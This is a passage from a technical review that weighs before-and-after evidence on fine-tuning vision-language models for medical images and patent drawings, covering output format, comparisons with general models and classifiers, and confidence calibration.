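Every method in the table improved on the base model, which started with almost no ability. LoRA did best on all five collections, even though it trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. These methods were baselines for the paper's own method, so its developers may have had less reason to tune them carefully. LoRA's advantage may also disappear when image quality changes. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) found that LoRA-tuned models lost nearly twice as much performance as fully fine-tuned ones when researchers altered the images.

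AUC only measures how well a model ranks images, and a clinic also needs a yes-or-no decision. On the pneumonia collection, CLIP without fine-tuning had an accuracy of 23.0% and an F1 of 37.4, exactly what a model would get by labelling every image as pneumonia when 23% of patients have it. Labelling every image as negative would give 77% accuracy. Full fine-tuning reached 65.9%, below that baseline, and LoRA reached 79.0%, just above it. Better ranking therefore didn't guarantee useful decisions, because someone still had to set a suitable threshold.

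### What happened to control

Few of these studies measured control directly. The best evidence on format comes from a test in which MedGemma had to turn images of laboratory reports into JSON, a structured text format that other software can read. The model had to extract each test's name, result, unit and other details. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives F1 scores for the medical models and their bases:

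| Reports in the test | Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 1 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 1 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 84 | 78 | 91 | 93 | 76 |
| 702 | 61 | 50 | 71 | 74 | 66 |
| 56 (synthetic) | 41 | 25 | 64 | 52 | 5 |
| 14 (public) | 83 | 85 | 85 | 89 | 69 |

The first MedGemma did worse than its base model, Gemma, on three of the four sets at the smaller size and on all four at the larger size. MedGemma 1.5 was trained on reports like those in the first three sets and beat Gemma there by 7 to 23 points. On the public set, which its training did not include, its lead was 2 points, measured on only 14 images. General medical training seems to have weakened this skill, and training on the required output restored it. F1 doesn't show whether the changes came from how well the models read values or from where they put them, because both kinds of error lower the score.

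MedGemma's results for locating body parts followed the same pattern. Models had to return the corners of a box in JSON, and the score was the overlap between the model's box and the correct box, divided by the total area they covered together. Gemma 3 4B scored 5.7% and the first MedGemma scored 3.1%. MedGemma 1.5 scored 38.0% after training on about 40,000 X-rays labelled with boxes.

Jeong and colleagues' results also contain indirect evidence about the effect of answer format. They ran the tests both with models writing freely and with output restricted to the answer letters, which removes errors caused by rambling or choosing two options. Without worked examples, the medical VLMs lost three of 16 comparisons when writing freely but only one with restricted output, and they won one in both cases. Some of the losses may therefore have come from poorly formed answers rather than weaker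 reading of images. A text-only model, BioMedGPT-LM-7B, shows this more clearly. On questions about clinical notes, it often refused or wrote irrelevant text, and it lost to its base model on all eight tests. With restricted output, it won four and lost three.

Fine-tuning gives developers the most control over the style of written reports. Google's developers concluded that they needed supervised fine-tuning to match the unstated style of MIMIC-CXR's radiology reports, whereas they could use reinforcement learning for their other tasks. They scored the reports with RadGraph F1, which compares the clinical findings in a generated report with those in the original. MedGemma scored 29.5 before the final training stages, and the finished model scored 30.3 after supervised fine-tuning on these reports. The later technical report lists MedGemma 1 4B at only 21.9. The prompts had also changed,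 and the score is sensitive to style, so a difference of that size does not necessarily mean that the model recognized less in the images.

Results on whole microscope slides need similar caution. MedGemma 1.5 scored 49.4 for word-sequence overlap with pathologists' diagnoses, while Gemma 3 4B scored 2.3 and Gemini 3 Pro, Google's much larger general model, scored 12.2. MedGemma 1.5 had trained on 335,825 slides with such diagnoses. The gap is good evidence that it learned how those pathologists write, but weaker evidence of how often each model would identify the disease.

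Other developers now train explicitly for format. *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* (2026) introduced FOLTMed, a medical model whose reinforcement learning rewarded replies for correct formatting, marking the right area of the image and covering the expected medical concepts. A format reward shows what the developers wanted, but a user would need to know how often replies comply before and after training.

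None of the same-base comparisons above gives a figure for how often a model's answer changed when a question about the same image was reworded. Google acknowledges that prompt changes sometimes had significant effects, which suggests that MedGemma 1.5 remains sensitive to them but does not show whether medical training made Gemma more or less so. Jeong and colleagues searched for the best prompt format for each model, which controls for this sensitivity but does not measure it.

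They also do not report how often a model declines to answer before and after fine-tuning. MedGemma's higher accuracy does not show whether it declines the right cases, because accuracy gives no credit for declining.

### General models and ordinary image classifiers

A hospital choosing a system today would compare a specialised model with the best general ones, not only with its own base. The two MedGemma reports show how quickly that comparison has changed:

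| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 1.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert X-rays (F1) | 37.0 | 51.2 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| ChestX-ray14 X-rays (F1) | 39.2 | 46.9 | 50.1 | 48.4 |
| Microscope patches (accuracy) | 42.7 | 59.1 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
| Skin photographs (accuracy) | 81.0 | 84.0 | 71.8 | 73.5 |
| Retina photographs (accuracy) | 27.7 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 76.8 |

One generation of general models removed most of MedGemma's lead on X-rays and much of its lead on retinal images. MedGemma 1.5 was still ahead on microscope patches and retinal images, for which it had large specialist collections, but still well behind on skin images. On MedXpertQA's combined text and image questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% and MedGemma 1.5 scored 26.4%. The comparison is approximate because Google changed its prompts between the two reports. General models may also have improved partly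 because test questions leaked into their training data, a risk that the *MedGemma Technical Report* raises for older public tests.

Independent tests from 2026 also had mixed results. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) scored models' explanations of medical images on five attributes, including the findings, factual accuracy and readability. MedGemma-27B averaged 67.2, behind Gemini 2.5 Flash (70.6) but ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 (64.1) and GPT-5.5 (60.6). MedGemma-4B averaged only 47.8, so the specialised model's performance depended on size as well as medical training. On diagnosis questions, *A visual large language foundational model for medical image recognition* reports 0.79 for MedGemma-27B and 0.77 for ChatGPT-5.2 on one automatic text score. *MedFM-Robust* found that general models did well on medical VQA but failed at locating findings in the image.

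Specialised models have practical advantages even when accuracy is equal. MedGemma 4B cost about 1/500 as much to run as the most expensive model in Google's 2025 comparison. A hospital can also run it locally and freeze the version, so a supplier's update can't change the model's answers.

For a narrow task with a fixed list of answers, a conventional image classifier may be better than either kind of VLM. In *Lost in the Hype*, Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune 14 medical VLMs, including MedGemma 1.5, on three tasks: classifying 780 breast ultrasound images, detecting COVID-19 in 746 CT images, and detecting pneumonia in 5,856 X-rays of young children. The medical VLMs struggled to match even the average performance of 23 conventional classifiers.

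To find out why, Zhu and colleagues trained small classifiers on the signals from each layer of each VLM. The connector between the image encoder and the language model usually preserved the information needed for the diagnosis, but the language model sometimes lost some of it. The accuracy of the final written answer rarely matched that of the classifier trained on the last layer, and was sometimes lower. Converting a diagnosis into text can therefore lose information that a classifier, which scores each category directly, would have used.

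The result may not hold for every way of training. Zhu and colleagues used one LoRA setting and 20 passes through fairly small datasets, one of them made up of CT images taken from preprints. Google's fully fine-tuned MedGemma came much closer to specialised models, with 87.8% accuracy against 88.9% for collapsed lungs and an F1 of 94.5 against 97.3 for bowel tissue, though it still scored slightly lower despite being much larger. On retinal disease, MedGemma's image encoder reached an AUC of 0.86 with a simple classifier on top, compared with 0.76 using text matching, but the average gain across eight microscope tasks was only about one point. A simple classifier also keeps every answer within its fixed list, but it can't write a report or answer a follow-up question.

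### Are poor tests or poor training data to blame?

Defenders of medical fine-tuning can argue that weak results reflect bad tests. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* makes this argument about SLAKE, where the score fell from 72.3 for the first MedGemma to 59.8 for MedGemma 1.5. The score counts words shared with a reference answer, and the reference answers have no standard wording, so a correct answer can lose points for its phrasing.

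The criticism is fair, but it also weakens evidence in favour of fine-tuning. The first MedGemma had trained on SLAKE material, so its lead over Gemma (72.3 to 40.2) could partly reflect familiar phrasing. Phrasing can't explain the whole lead, though, because MedGemma also scored higher on SLAKE's closed questions, which have fixed answers (87.6% to 53.0%).

Faulty labels could also hide a real difference between models. Google's developers left PathVQA, the largest visual test that Jeong and colleagues used, out of MedGemma's training because of concerns about its quality. If a share e of the labels on yes-or-no questions is wrong at random, the measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by (1 − 2e). With 10% of labels wrong, a 10-point advantage would still appear as 8 points, far more than the roughly 2 points that chance could explain on PathVQA, so bad labels could hide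 a small benefit there but not a large one.

A stronger objection is that the tests were narrow. Jeong and colleagues used only questions with fixed answers, and acknowledged that medical models might do better at open-ended work. Their fine-tuning results for images also come from just two models and three datasets.

Poor training data explains more of the difference between the old and new results. LLaVA-Med and Med-Flamingo were trained mainly on published articles, which may already have been in general models' training data. MedGemma was trained on a large collection of hospital images and reports. Its strengths closely match its training data. Its scores for locating body parts and describing whole slides jumped only when MedGemma 1.5 added examples of those tasks. But MedGemma also had a newer base model, a retrained image encoder and further training with a teacher model and reinforcement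 learning. Separating these causes would require training two copies of one base model by the same method, one on published figures and the other on hospital data, then testing both at hospitals that contributed to neither training set.

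## Before-and-after comparisons on patent drawings and other legal diagrams

Four projects tested whether training helps a VLM to label patent drawings, describe them, draft text around them or search for similar designs. All four reported higher scores afterwards, but much of the improvement may come from learning the expected labels and phrasing. Studies of accident sketches and engineering plans have mostly used general models without further training.

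### Why the drawings are hard to read

Patent drawings lack the colour and shading of photographs, and their reference numbers have to be looked up in the text. A drawing may show a box marked 114, but a reader needs the patent's description to learn that 114 is a processor. To match a number to a part, a model often has to follow a thin line between them, which can vanish when software shrinks the image. A line three pixels wide in a drawing 4,096 pixels across becomes about 0.3 pixels wide when the drawing is reduced to 384 pixels, the image size in *PatentLMM*.

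Special projections add to the difficulty. An exploded view separates parts that touch in the real object. In a cross-section, hatching marks material that the view cuts through, but a model trained mainly on photographs could mistake it for a surface pattern.

Some conventions also have legal effect. In US design patents, which protect a product's appearance, solid lines show the claimed design. Applicants use broken lines for surroundings they do not claim, or to mark the boundary of the claim. If an applicant draws the sole of a shoe in solid lines and the rest in broken lines, the patent covers only the sole. But engineers often use broken lines for hidden edges. A model that learned the engineering meaning could name every part correctly and still misjudge what the patent protects. The four projects' main tests do not measure this kind of error, because they score labels, wording or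 search results without separating claimed lines from unclaimed ones.

### Identifying the type of figure

Awale and colleagues, funded by the European Patent Office's research programme, made the most informative comparison. They wanted to sort figures automatically so that patent examiners could filter search results. They trained only the connector of InstructBLIP, a general VLM, separately for each of four tasks, using up to 150 figures per label. Accuracy levelled off at about 80 figures per label.

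One task was to sort figures into ten types, such as graphs and technical drawings. The researchers compared a single open question with yes-or-no questions, one for each type, and with a tournament of multiple-choice questions. In the tournament, the model chose one type from each group of five, then chose between the two winners.

| How the researchers asked | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
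|---|---|---|
| Open question | 31.0% | 87.3% |
| Five options at a time | 73.3% | 87.1% |
| Yes-or-no question for each type | 46.4% | 67.3% |

Much of the gain from training seems to have come from learning which labels were allowed. Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on the open question, adding 56 points. Listing the options in the question raised the untrained model's accuracy by 42 points, to 73.3%, which is about three quarters of the gain from training. An untrained model might call a figure "a sketch of a machine", which is reasonable but is not one of the ten types. After training, it would answer "technical drawing".

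The three-quarters figure depends on how many options appear at once. When all ten were in one question, the untrained model scored 57.7%, which recovers only about half of the gain. With five options at a time, training added 14 points, but some of that improvement may come from learning the collection's own rules for separating similar types rather than from reading the drawings better.

After training, accuracy varied by 20 points across the three ways of asking, down from 42, which is encouraging for control. The model became almost equally accurate on open and multiple-choice questions. It may still have given different answers about the same figure depending on how it was asked, since two methods can reach the same accuracy with different mistakes. A user who cannot train a model could still get much of the benefit by listing the options, but would have to ask three questions per figure.

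*Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) offers a possible explanation for improvement without changes to the image encoder. The researchers used LoRA to train VLMs on general diagrams made of nodes and links. Accuracy rose on every property tested, even when they trained only the language model. The encoder must already have captured some of the relevant information, which the language model learned to use. Training the encoder as well helped mainly with properties it had captured poorly.

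### Projections, patent classes and objects

Awale and colleagues' other three tasks were harder, and the label-learning explanation fits some of them better than others. The last column below gives the better score from two conventional image classifiers, ResNet50 and ResNeXt101, which the researchers also trained with up to 150 figures per label. All scores are percentages of exact matches.

| Task | Labels | Open question, before | Five options, before | Open question, after | Five options, after | Conventional classifier |
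|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 7 | 11.6 | 18.0 | 34.6 | 24.3 | 38.8 |
| Patent class | 32 | 5.1 | 18.1 | 18.9 | 25.2 | 16.8 |
| Object shown | 1,447 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 18.2 | 17.6 | 48.0 |

For patent class, listing the options for the untrained model recovered nearly all of the gain that training produced on open questions. The same step recovered little more than a quarter of the gain for projection and about an eighth for objects. Training must have taught the model more than a list of names in those two tasks, although the object test is hard for an untrained model. With 1,447 names and five options at a time, the tournament takes five rounds and 364 questions, and one wrong choice can eliminate the correct name. Even the trained model's 17.6% accuracy corresponds to choosing correctly about 71% of the time in each round, since 0.71⁵ is about 0.18.

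On the open question about projection, the untrained model did no better than random guessing among seven labels, which would be right 14% of the time. The trained model was still wrong on about two-thirds of the figures. The researchers suggest that the differences between projections are subtle and that the model may attend more to the object than to the angle of view. With 1,000 test figures, the classifier's four-point lead on projection could be due to chance, but its 30-point lead on objects could not.

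Faulty labels make all of these scores less certain. The figure-type labels build on a hand-labelled collection, but a program extracted the names of projections and objects from the patents' references to their figures. Awale and colleagues then used keyword rules to sort the projections and grouped 132,890 object names by similarity. The resulting labels could be arbitrary. For example, one drawing was labelled "chair", so the answer "office chair" counted as wrong.

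To allow for such cases, the researchers had another language model judge whether the answer and the label meant the same thing. It agreed with a human annotator on 77% of 200 results. By this measure, the trained model identified 42.2% of objects from open questions, and the conventional classifier identified 56.3%. Training appeared to help less when the model chose from five options, where its score for objects rose only from 29.9% to 33.3%. With yes-or-no questions, the score fell from 24.4% to 18.8%, although exact matches had risen. Some of the training had therefore taught the model the dataset's preferred names for objects it could already roughly identify.

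### Describing a figure in words

Describing a drawing is a harder test for a model than choosing a label, because the description has to connect the drawing's parts to their numbers. *PatentLMM* compared models before and after training on patent figures and their descriptions. The table gives BLEU-4 scores out of 100, which measure how closely a model's description matches the patent's own in sequences of one to four words.

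| Model | Brief descriptions | Detailed descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, untrained | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4V, untrained | 8.6 | 6.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned | 25.0 | 11.1 |
| PatentLMM | 36.7 | 15.0 |

Fine-tuning clearly taught LLaVA-1.5 to write in the style of a patent, but how much it improved the model's reading of the figures is less clear. On detailed descriptions, GPT-4V, a general OpenAI model used without fine-tuning, shared more single words with the patents than the fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 (a score of 40.0 against 36.9). The fine-tuned model scored higher only on measures that compare longer word sequences, which depend more on phrasing.

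BLEU also gives little weight to mistakes that matter a lot in a patent. A 100-word description that matches the original except for one wrong reference number would still score about 97. PatentLMM's published example contains this kind of error, numbering a touchscreen 160 when the patent numbers it 180. The same output calls the device a "mobile smartphone", which is narrower than the patent's "exemplary electronic device". An applicant may have chosen the broader phrase deliberately.

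The developers checked 50 test samples by hand. They found invented part numbers in 12 detailed descriptions and numbers attached to the wrong part in 10. They blamed both problems largely on shrinking the images, which blurred the leading lines. Five detailed descriptions contained invented links to other figures, because the training descriptions mentioned figures the model never saw and so trained it to supply information missing from its input.

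PatentLMM's descriptions scored higher for fluency than for accuracy when its developers asked GPT-4V to rate 1,000 brief and 1,000 detailed ones from 0 to 2. The brief descriptions averaged 2.00 for fluency and 1.18 for accuracy, and the detailed ones averaged 1.85 and 0.78. GPT-4V may misread patent figures too, so the accuracy ratings are rough. Even so, a reader could not safely judge whether a description was right by how well it was written.

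PatentLMM also relied heavily on the printed text that separate optical character recognition (OCR) software extracts from a figure. When that text was withheld at test time, the score for brief descriptions fell from 36.7 to 2.8. A version trained without OCR text scored 19.2. Training with OCR text therefore improved the model when the text was available but made it far worse when the text was missing, which is a risk for scanned or hand-drawn figures that OCR software cannot read.

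### Drafting a patent from claims and drawings

*PatentVision* fine-tuned Gemma 3, LLaVA 1.6 and Llama 3.2 for a longer task, drafting a patent's specification (the full written description of the invention). The dataset had about 230,000 examples, all from the patent class for electronic data processing, with 1,000 set aside for testing. The fine-tuned models beat their original versions on all ten automatic measures of similarity to the actual patent text. They also beat PatentFormer, an earlier system that used no images.

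The developers describe this as evidence that the system understands drawings, but the inputs make that hard to judge. Each prompt listed component names and numbers that the developers had extracted from the paragraph the model was supposed to write. If the original paragraph said that "the processor 114 controls the display 118", the prompt already paired "processor" with 114 and "display" with 118. The list could also show the model which parts to discuss, because it left out parts that the paragraph did not mention.

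The developers did this because patent drafters usually have the original drawing in a program such as Visio, from which software can extract labels easily. The method may therefore suit a drafting tool, but it doesn't test whether the model can match numbers to parts by sight, which PatentLMM often got wrong. The system also ranked candidate paragraphs by how well they matched the claim and the listed components and kept only the best one, which would hide some of the model's errors.

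The comparison with PatentFormer also does not isolate the effect of the images, because PatentFormer uses an older language model. A better test, which the paper does not run, would give the same fine-tuned model the same text with and without the drawing. The strongest evidence that the images helped is that the quality of the text generally improved as the developers raised the image resolution from 256 to 4,096 pixels.

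BERTScore, one of the ten measures, compares texts by similarity of meaning. It can be high even when the images given to a model contain no useful information. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 to explain how a sentence relates to a picture. The explanations scored about 89 out of 100 on BERTScore, and the score was very similar in an experiment that used black images. The pictures were not patent drawings, but the same weakness could affect any test that compares generated text with a reference.

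PatentVision's results peaked after three passes through the training data and got worse after a fourth, which its developers interpret as overfitting. The similarity scores do not show whether the models were already overconfident by the third pass, which can happen while accuracy is still improving.

Some newer systems use fine-tuning more selectively. *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (2026) introduced a system in which only the model that writes claims is fine-tuned. Writing claims is a text-only task with strict rules of style. The VLM that reads the figures and writes the specification was not fine-tuned, because specifications are extremely long.

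### Searching for similar designs

Design patents contain little text, so examiners and applicants depend on finding similar drawings. In *DesignCLIP*, Wang, Shomee and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP further on 285,391 US design patents paired with generated captions. The table shows results for one size of the model.

| Test | CLIP | DesignCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right drawing from a caption (top five results) | 7.5% | 29.8% |
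| Finding the right caption from a drawing (top five results) | 6.9% | 28.4% |
| Choosing among 33 patent classes, with no added classifier | 10.9% | 14.7% |
| Choosing among 33 patent classes, with a trained classifier added | 43.1% | 45.4% |

Fine-tuning improved search about fourfold but barely changed classification. Without an added classifier, DesignCLIP was only slightly more accurate than always choosing the most common class, which would be right about 12% of the time, going by the class counts in the paper. Part of the search gain may come from learning how the captions describe shapes and functions, and a patent examiner's search terms could be quite different.

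In a smaller experiment, DesignCLIP did worse with three views combined than with front views alone. It put the right drawing in its top five results 12.1% of the time with front views, 9.1% with top views, 8.2% with side views and 8.6% with all three. Wang and colleagues note that many new designs differ from older ones mainly at the front, so several patents can fit the same side or top view equally well.

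Training also improved searches that start from a drawing, raising average ranking quality on a standard test from 0.645 to 0.698 on a scale from 0 to 1. Such tests usually measure whether a model finds other drawings from the same patent, which is easier to check than whether it finds an earlier design that would threaten a new one. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) explains that US courts decide whether a product infringes a design patent by asking if an ordinary observer, paying the attention a purchaser usually gives, would find the two designs substantially the same. A high similarity score can help a lawyer find candidates, but it does not establish that two designs meet this legal standard, particularly if the shared features appear in broken lines.

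### Accident sketches, engineering plans and trademarks

Research on accident sketches has relied more on better prompts than on fine-tuning. In *CrashAgent*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) turned US government crash reports into simulations for testing self-driving cars. They found that general VLMs had trouble counting lanes and locating vehicles, so they divided each sketch into simpler images, asked about the roads, lanes and vehicles separately, and gave some answers priority when the results conflicted. This improved lane counts for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 on synthetic road layouts, although Claude did not always benefit at complicated intersections. The method lets a user control which details the model examines without changing any weights.

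*Advanced Assistance for Traffic Crash Analysis* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also avoided fine-tuning. Its system combined written reports, scene diagrams and data from vehicles' event recorders to work out which car had struck the other in 277 rear-end collisions. The researchers report 100% accuracy in 4,155 trials, but there were 15 trials per crash, so far fewer cases were independent. On the 39 most complex crashes, analysts without specialist training were right 92.3% of the time. The system's score does not show how well it read the diagrams, because the reports and recorder data contained much of the same information. The result is also a poor guide to disputed accidents at junctions, because all the crashes were rear-end collisions.

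Engineering drawings have much in common with site plans. *LED-BENCH* (2026) tests recent general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on large engineering drawings. Three language models judge each answer against a reference, and an answer with any wrong number or missing essential detail scores zero. This scoring would catch many of the errors that BLEU misses. The judges' majority decision matched human labels for 95.6% of 90 sampled answers. Running the same test on a model before and after fine-tuning would give much better evidence than text overlap, but the test would still need questions about legal meaning, such as which side of a boundary line belongs to which owner.

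For trademarks, *From Unlearning to UNBRANDING* (2025) measures how often a VLM names a brand without enough visual evidence, with a separate rate for each combination of model and prompt. This measure could show whether fine-tuning increases this error, but the paper uses VLMs to check generated images and does not compare the VLMs before and after legal training.

### Confidence in answers about drawings

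The four patent projects report accuracy, text similarity and search quality, but not ECE or the AUROC of confidence, so their results cannot show whether training on patent drawings makes a model overconfident. Researchers could test this with DesignCLIP's match scores or InstructBLIP's token probabilities.

Awale and colleagues used those token probabilities in one place. When the model answered "yes" to several labels for the same figure, they chose the "yes" with the highest probability. This can happen often with a long list, since a model that was right on 90% of yes-or-no questions would wrongly accept about 145 of the 1,447 object names for each drawing. After training, this method found the exact object name only 6.7% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the open question. The probabilities may have been a poor guide to which "yes" was right, although the model could also have said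 "no" to the correct name.

Another approach is to ask the model directly about its uncertainty. *PatentAgentBench* (2026) includes a prompt for assessing the risk of infringing a design patent, which requires the model to describe only visible details, mark parts that are unseen or uncertain, and finish with the limits of the available views. The search that follows uses this description instead of the image, so an unmarked error could lead to the wrong patents. To find out whether fine-tuning makes such errors more likely, researchers would need drawings on which patent professionals had already marked the uncertain parts.

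## Measurements of confidence: are fine-tuned models more overconfident?

Studies disagree about whether medical fine-tuning makes VLMs overconfident, partly because they measure different things. A model that is always 100% confident gets a lower ECE just by answering more questions correctly. Average confidence can also move closer to accuracy while the confidence scores become useless for finding errors. Cross-entropy training and rewards for correct answers could both inflate confidence, for the reasons given earlier, but how often they do has to be measured.

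All the measurements here concern medical images because the patent projects did not report calibration. Such measurements are uncommon even in medicine. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reviewed 51 pathology systems and found none that reported calibrated confidence.

### Medical models against general ones

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, asked four models 1,179 closed questions from three medical VQA collections and had them state their confidence with each answer. They also tried asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and used the highest probability as the model's confidence. The table shows averages over the three collections.

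| Model | Training | ECE | AUROC of confidence | ECE with several guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical, supervised | 44.3% | 0.49 | 42.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General | 32.7% | 0.56 | 32.8% |
| Molmo | General | 27.7% | 0.52 | 39.7% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical, GRPO | 25.6% | 0.50 | 19.6% |

Du and colleagues point to LLaVA-Med's high ECE and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. That may be true, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. LLaVA-NeXT uses a language model of the same size and family as LLaVA-Med's (Mistral 7B), but it is an upgraded general design, not LLaVA-Med's base model. Molmo comes from a different developer. MedVLM-R1 also had medical training, but its ECE was the lowest of the four, 18.7 points below LLaVA-Med's. That gap is larger than the gap between LLaVA-Med and either general model.

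Du and colleagues tested MedVLM-R1 in response to a reviewer who had criticised the lack of reasoning models. The published paper's conclusion about medical models is still based only on LLaVA-Med.

The paper also omits each model's accuracy, so readers can't tell whether LLaVA-Med was unusually confident or unusually inaccurate. If a model always states 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate. LLaVA-Med could therefore have reached an ECE of 44.3% by being fully confident every time and wrong on 44.3% of questions. An equally confident but more accurate model would have had a lower ECE. When another reviewer asked for accuracy, the reply gave only one pair of figures, 60.6% before the paper's correction method and 64.2% after it, and didn't name the model.

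The wording of the prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model. Asking for several guesses raised Molmo's ECE by 12 points, to within 3 points of LLaVA-Med's. With that prompt, LLaVA-Med's AUROC was exactly 0.50 on all three collections, the score a model gets if it gives every answer the same confidence.

The AUROC results are clearer than the ECE results. With the ordinary prompt, none of the four models' stated confidence helped much to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever their training. The paper's correction method hardly changed this. It warned the model against confident errors, challenged its answer and used a second language model to revise the confidence. LLaVA-Med's ECE fell to 26.2%, but its AUROC rose only to 0.55. The method mostly lowered confidence towards average accuracy, without identifying which answers were likely to be wrong.

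*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues, 2026) makes a closer comparison, between MedGemma and its base family, Gemma 3. The models classified small microscope images of bowel tissue with accuracies of 40.6% and 35.5%, respectively, and neither was accurate enough to use. MedGemma stated the same confidence for 96% of the images, and its AUROC was 0.50 on one image collection and 0.53 on another. Gemma 3 stated nine different confidence values, and its AUROC reached 0.70.

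This apparent loss from medical training depends on the prompt. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen MedGemma's prompt for its classification score. When they restructured it, setting aside the least confident cases improved MedGemma's accuracy on the rest by about as much as it did for Gemma 3. MedGemma could still produce a useful confidence score, but not with the prompt that gave the best classifications.

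### Match scores in CLIP-type models

For MVC-Bench, Sharifdeen and colleagues tested 546 combinations of CLIP-type model, image collection and calibration method, each with three random seeds, for a total of 1,638 runs. The images were retina photographs, microscope images and chest X-rays.

They conclude that medical pretraining generally improves calibration. Despite the number of runs, the evidence for this is limited, because they tested the four general CLIP models only on retina photographs. On those photographs, with ordinary prompt tuning (CoOp), ECE averaged 4.6% for the general models and 4.4% for the medical models. Random seeds alone could produce a difference of that size, since the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.25 points for BioMedCLIP to 2.49 for MedCLIP.

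The paper's larger gap comes partly from averaging over seven calibration methods. One of these, which ties a tuned model's scores to the range they had before tuning, left the general models with an ECE of 24% to 28% and the medical ones with less than 6%. The appendix lists identical figures for MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP under this method on all four retina collections, which looks like a copying error.

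The same appendix also gives each model's results with a hand-written prompt before any tuning, which allows a before-and-after comparison. In the table below, "familiar" means the model was tuned and tested on images from the same collection, and "new" means it was tuned on one collection and tested on others.

| Model and images | Accuracy untuned | ECE untuned | Accuracy, familiar | ECE, familiar | Accuracy, new | ECE, new |
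|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 8.6% | 24.3% | 69.2% | 4.4% | 32.9% | 33.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, retina | 11.2% | 25.9% | 68.1% | 3.9% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| MedCLIP, retina | 9.5% | 11.8% | 59.8% | 6.7% | 52.7% | 24.0% |
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 57.1% | 12.8% | 67.5% | 3.9% | 59.5% | 15.1% |
| BioMedCLIP, X-ray | 67.0% | 20.1% | 73.6% | 7.8% | 74.6% | 9.0% |
| MedCLIP, X-ray | 63.2% | 21.4% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 79.2% | 29.0% |

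On familiar collections, prompt tuning improved calibration in every row except the last. The untuned general models graded only about 10% of retina photographs correctly, which is worse than guessing among the five grades. With five options, the highest probability can't be below 20%, so a model that is right 10% of the time must be overconfident. Tuning raised accuracy to nearly 70%, and confidence after tuning was close to that figure.

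This conflicts with Basu and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that medical prompt tuning raised calibration error along with accuracy. Initial performance may explain some of the difference, because a model that is almost always wrong at first has a lot of room to improve.

MedCLIP on X-rays, the paper's main example of a badly calibrated medical model, was underconfident. On one of the two X-ray collections, it was right 79.5% of the time with an ECE of 29.3%. Overconfidence of that size would require average confidence above 100%, so its confidence must have been about 50%. The same calculation gives about 33% on the other collection. A model would produce these values if it split its probability almost equally between two or three categories. Tuning raised its average accuracy by 2.6 points while its confidence stayed at about 42%, so its ECE also rose by 2.6 points.

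Sharifdeen and colleagues also report underconfidence in most of the other models. They propose a training penalty that raises confidence by widening the margins between the right category and the others. The penalty gave a lower ECE than ordinary prompt tuning in 10 of 12 settings. The two exceptions were models for microscope images, which were already overconfident. Narrow training can therefore leave a model underconfident, at least with prompt tuning.

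### When the images come from elsewhere

With ordinary prompt tuning, average ECE was higher on new image collections than on familiar ones in all 12 combinations of model and image type. CLIP ViT-B/16 had the largest increase. Its ECE on retina photographs rose from 4.4% to 33.7%, while its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 32.9%. Those figures imply average confidence of about 67% on the new photographs, close to the model's accuracy on familiar ones, so its confidence apparently stayed about the same while its error rate more than doubled.

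Not every increase reflects a real change in behaviour. MedCLIP's ECE on X-rays seems to rise from 24.0% to 29.0%, but the first figure averages two collections and the second covers only one. On that collection, ECE was about 29% whether the developers had tuned the model on it or on other data.

Sharifdeen and colleagues tested whether a hospital could choose a calibration method on the training images and keep it for its own patients. They ranked seven methods by ECE on a familiar collection and again on a new one, then compared the two orders using Kendall's correlation, where 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. The average over 30 comparisons was −0.06, with 17 negative values and 13 positive.

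None of the positive correlations was statistically significant, but with only seven methods, this is weak evidence that the rankings didn't carry over. About 18 of the 21 pairs of methods would have to stay in the same order for a single comparison to pass the usual test. The near-zero average correlation is better evidence. The result also depends on the measure, since the rankings of several CLIP models on retina photographs were partly preserved under adaptive calibration error (ACE).

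The choice of tuning method had a large effect even on familiar images. Sharifdeen and colleagues compared six ways of learning prompts on the four retina collections, using the same base model and no separate calibration method:

| Prompt-tuning method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| HiCroPL | 75.5% | 3.5% |
| CoOp | 69.2% | 4.4% |
| KgCoOp | 68.1% | 4.8% |
| MaPLe | 69.3% | 5.4% |
| PromptSRC | 72.0% | 11.5% |
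| ProGrad | 66.3% | 23.1% |

In the averages above, calculated from the paper's appendix, HiCroPL had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error, and ProGrad was worst on both. These averages do not support the paper's claims that there is a trade-off between accuracy and calibration and that PromptSRC is the most accurate method. A developer who picked PromptSRC over CoOp would gain about 3 points of accuracy but more than double the calibration error. Using HiCroPL would avoid having to choose between the two.

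### One model before and after reinforcement learning

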